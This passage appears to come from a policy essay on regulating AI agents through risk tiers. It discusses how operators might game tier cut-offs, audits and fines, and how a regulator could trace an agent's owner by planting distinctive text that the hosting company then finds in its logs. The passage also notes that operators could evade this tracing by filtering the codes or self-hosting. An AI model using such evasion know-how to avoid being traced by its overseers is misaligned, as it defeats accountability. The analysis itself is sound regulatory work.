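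Basing tiers on effective reach is the most direct remedy, because it changes the easiest way to get a lower tier. If a tier depends on whether B's login can delete records, B's owner has to revoke that permission to leave the tier. Rewriting B's stated purpose or moving B to a laptop wouldn't change its tier. Operators could still split an agent to get a lower tier, though, and the tiers wouldn't account for harm from advice that people follow.

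To stop operators from getting a lower tier by splitting an agent into several, regulators need a rule that counts linked agents together. They could count agents with the same owner as one if the agents pass data to each other, or if one faulty instruction could make them all fail. The ten record-keeping agents would then count as one agent with access to 50,000 records, unless the owner could show that a fault would stop after the first 5,000.

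To apply this rule, the regulator has to know whose agents they are. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent through the company that hosts its model. An authorised body places distinctive text where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a support message. The hosting company then searches its logs for that text within a narrow period to find the account responsible. If the operator might filter out such codes, the authorised body can instead use a combination of topic and style that the agent needs to do its task.

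Chocron and colleagues designed their method to trace harmful agents, not to assign tiers, but it could reveal that separately registered agents use one account. It wouldn't prove that they form one workflow, since a large company may run many unrelated agents on the same account. An operator could open several accounts or run the model on its own machines, where the method doesn't work. A scheme that gave a lower tier to agents on private machines would therefore reward operators for making their agents harder to trace.

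Auditors can test other claims by inspecting code and logs. Inspecting code, as Cihon and colleagues did, can show whether a program has an approval step, but not whether the approver reads the requests. An auditor can check that by planting errors and examining the approval timestamps. The operator usually holds these records, so the auditor should be able to compare them with logs from the database or the hosting company.

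An operator can prepare for an announced audit in ways that hide its usual practice. Volkswagen fitted cars with "defeat devices" that reduced emissions during tests, and an operator could likewise assign its most careful reviewer to B for the week of an inspection. Surprise tests would be harder to prepare for.

Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments instead of letting providers assess their own systems. They note that the Act limits outside assessment for now because certifiers have little experience. Gardhouse and colleagues add that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments currently struggle to provide. Auditors probably can't review every agent, but they might be able to review those that recently moved to a lower tier.

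How well a fine deters false declarations depends on the chance of getting caught. If *p* is the chance of detection and *S* is what the operator saves, the expected fine exceeds the saving only if the fine is larger than *S* divided by *p*. For a saving of €400,000, the fine would have to exceed €8 million at a 5% chance of detection, but only €800,000 at 50%. Better evidence can therefore reduce the fine needed by making detection more likely.

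A penalty also needs a statement that someone can prove false, such as "B cannot delete customer records" rather than "a person meaningfully supervises B." Regulators should probably punish concealment more severely than honest mistakes, or companies may avoid searching for surplus permissions in case they find some.

Duties that increase gradually would reduce the reward for small adjustments. If Tier 1 costs an operator $100,000 a year more than Tier 2, lowering a score from 29 to 28 to reach Tier 2 would save $100,000. If the cost instead rose by $3,000 per point, the same adjustment would save $3,000, which may not be worth an engineer's time. An auditor could, for example, sample more of B's merges as B gains the ability to change more records. But some duties can't increase gradually, since B either needs approval before a deletion or doesn't. A gradual scale also makes it harder for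 a company to know exactly what it must do.

### Are the alternatives harder to game?

Defenders of tiers can reply that people can game any rule with a boundary. Some operators will find a way below a cut-off, but that doesn't show that tiers are a bad idea. It is more useful to compare tiers with uniform duties and case-by-case judgement.

If every agent had the same duties, B's owner would gain nothing by adding a nominal approver. But strict duties would waste effort on A, and lighter ones would be too weak for B. The law would also still have to define an agent, so B's owner could try to argue that B is a scheduled script. Yew and colleagues describe a similar tactic, "reverse AI-washing", in which a company wraps a model in conventional software to argue that the product isn't AI.

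Case-by-case judgement gives an operator no fixed line to stay below, and an experienced official could see that ten agents with one timer are one system. It takes a lot of staff, though. If each review took two working days, reviewing 10,000 agents in a year would take about 90 full-time reviewers. Two officials might also treat similar agents differently, and an operator could still choose what to show them.

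California's new definition combines the two approaches. It keeps the SAE levels as a boundary but lets officials look beyond the manufacturer's label. A scheme for agents could similarly assign most tiers by rule and let a regulator override the result when the evidence contradicts the operator's declaration. The regulator would have to give reasons, and the operator would need a right to appeal. Officials would then need to closely examine only a small share of agents, such as those just below a cut-off and those whose tier fell while their permissions stayed the same.
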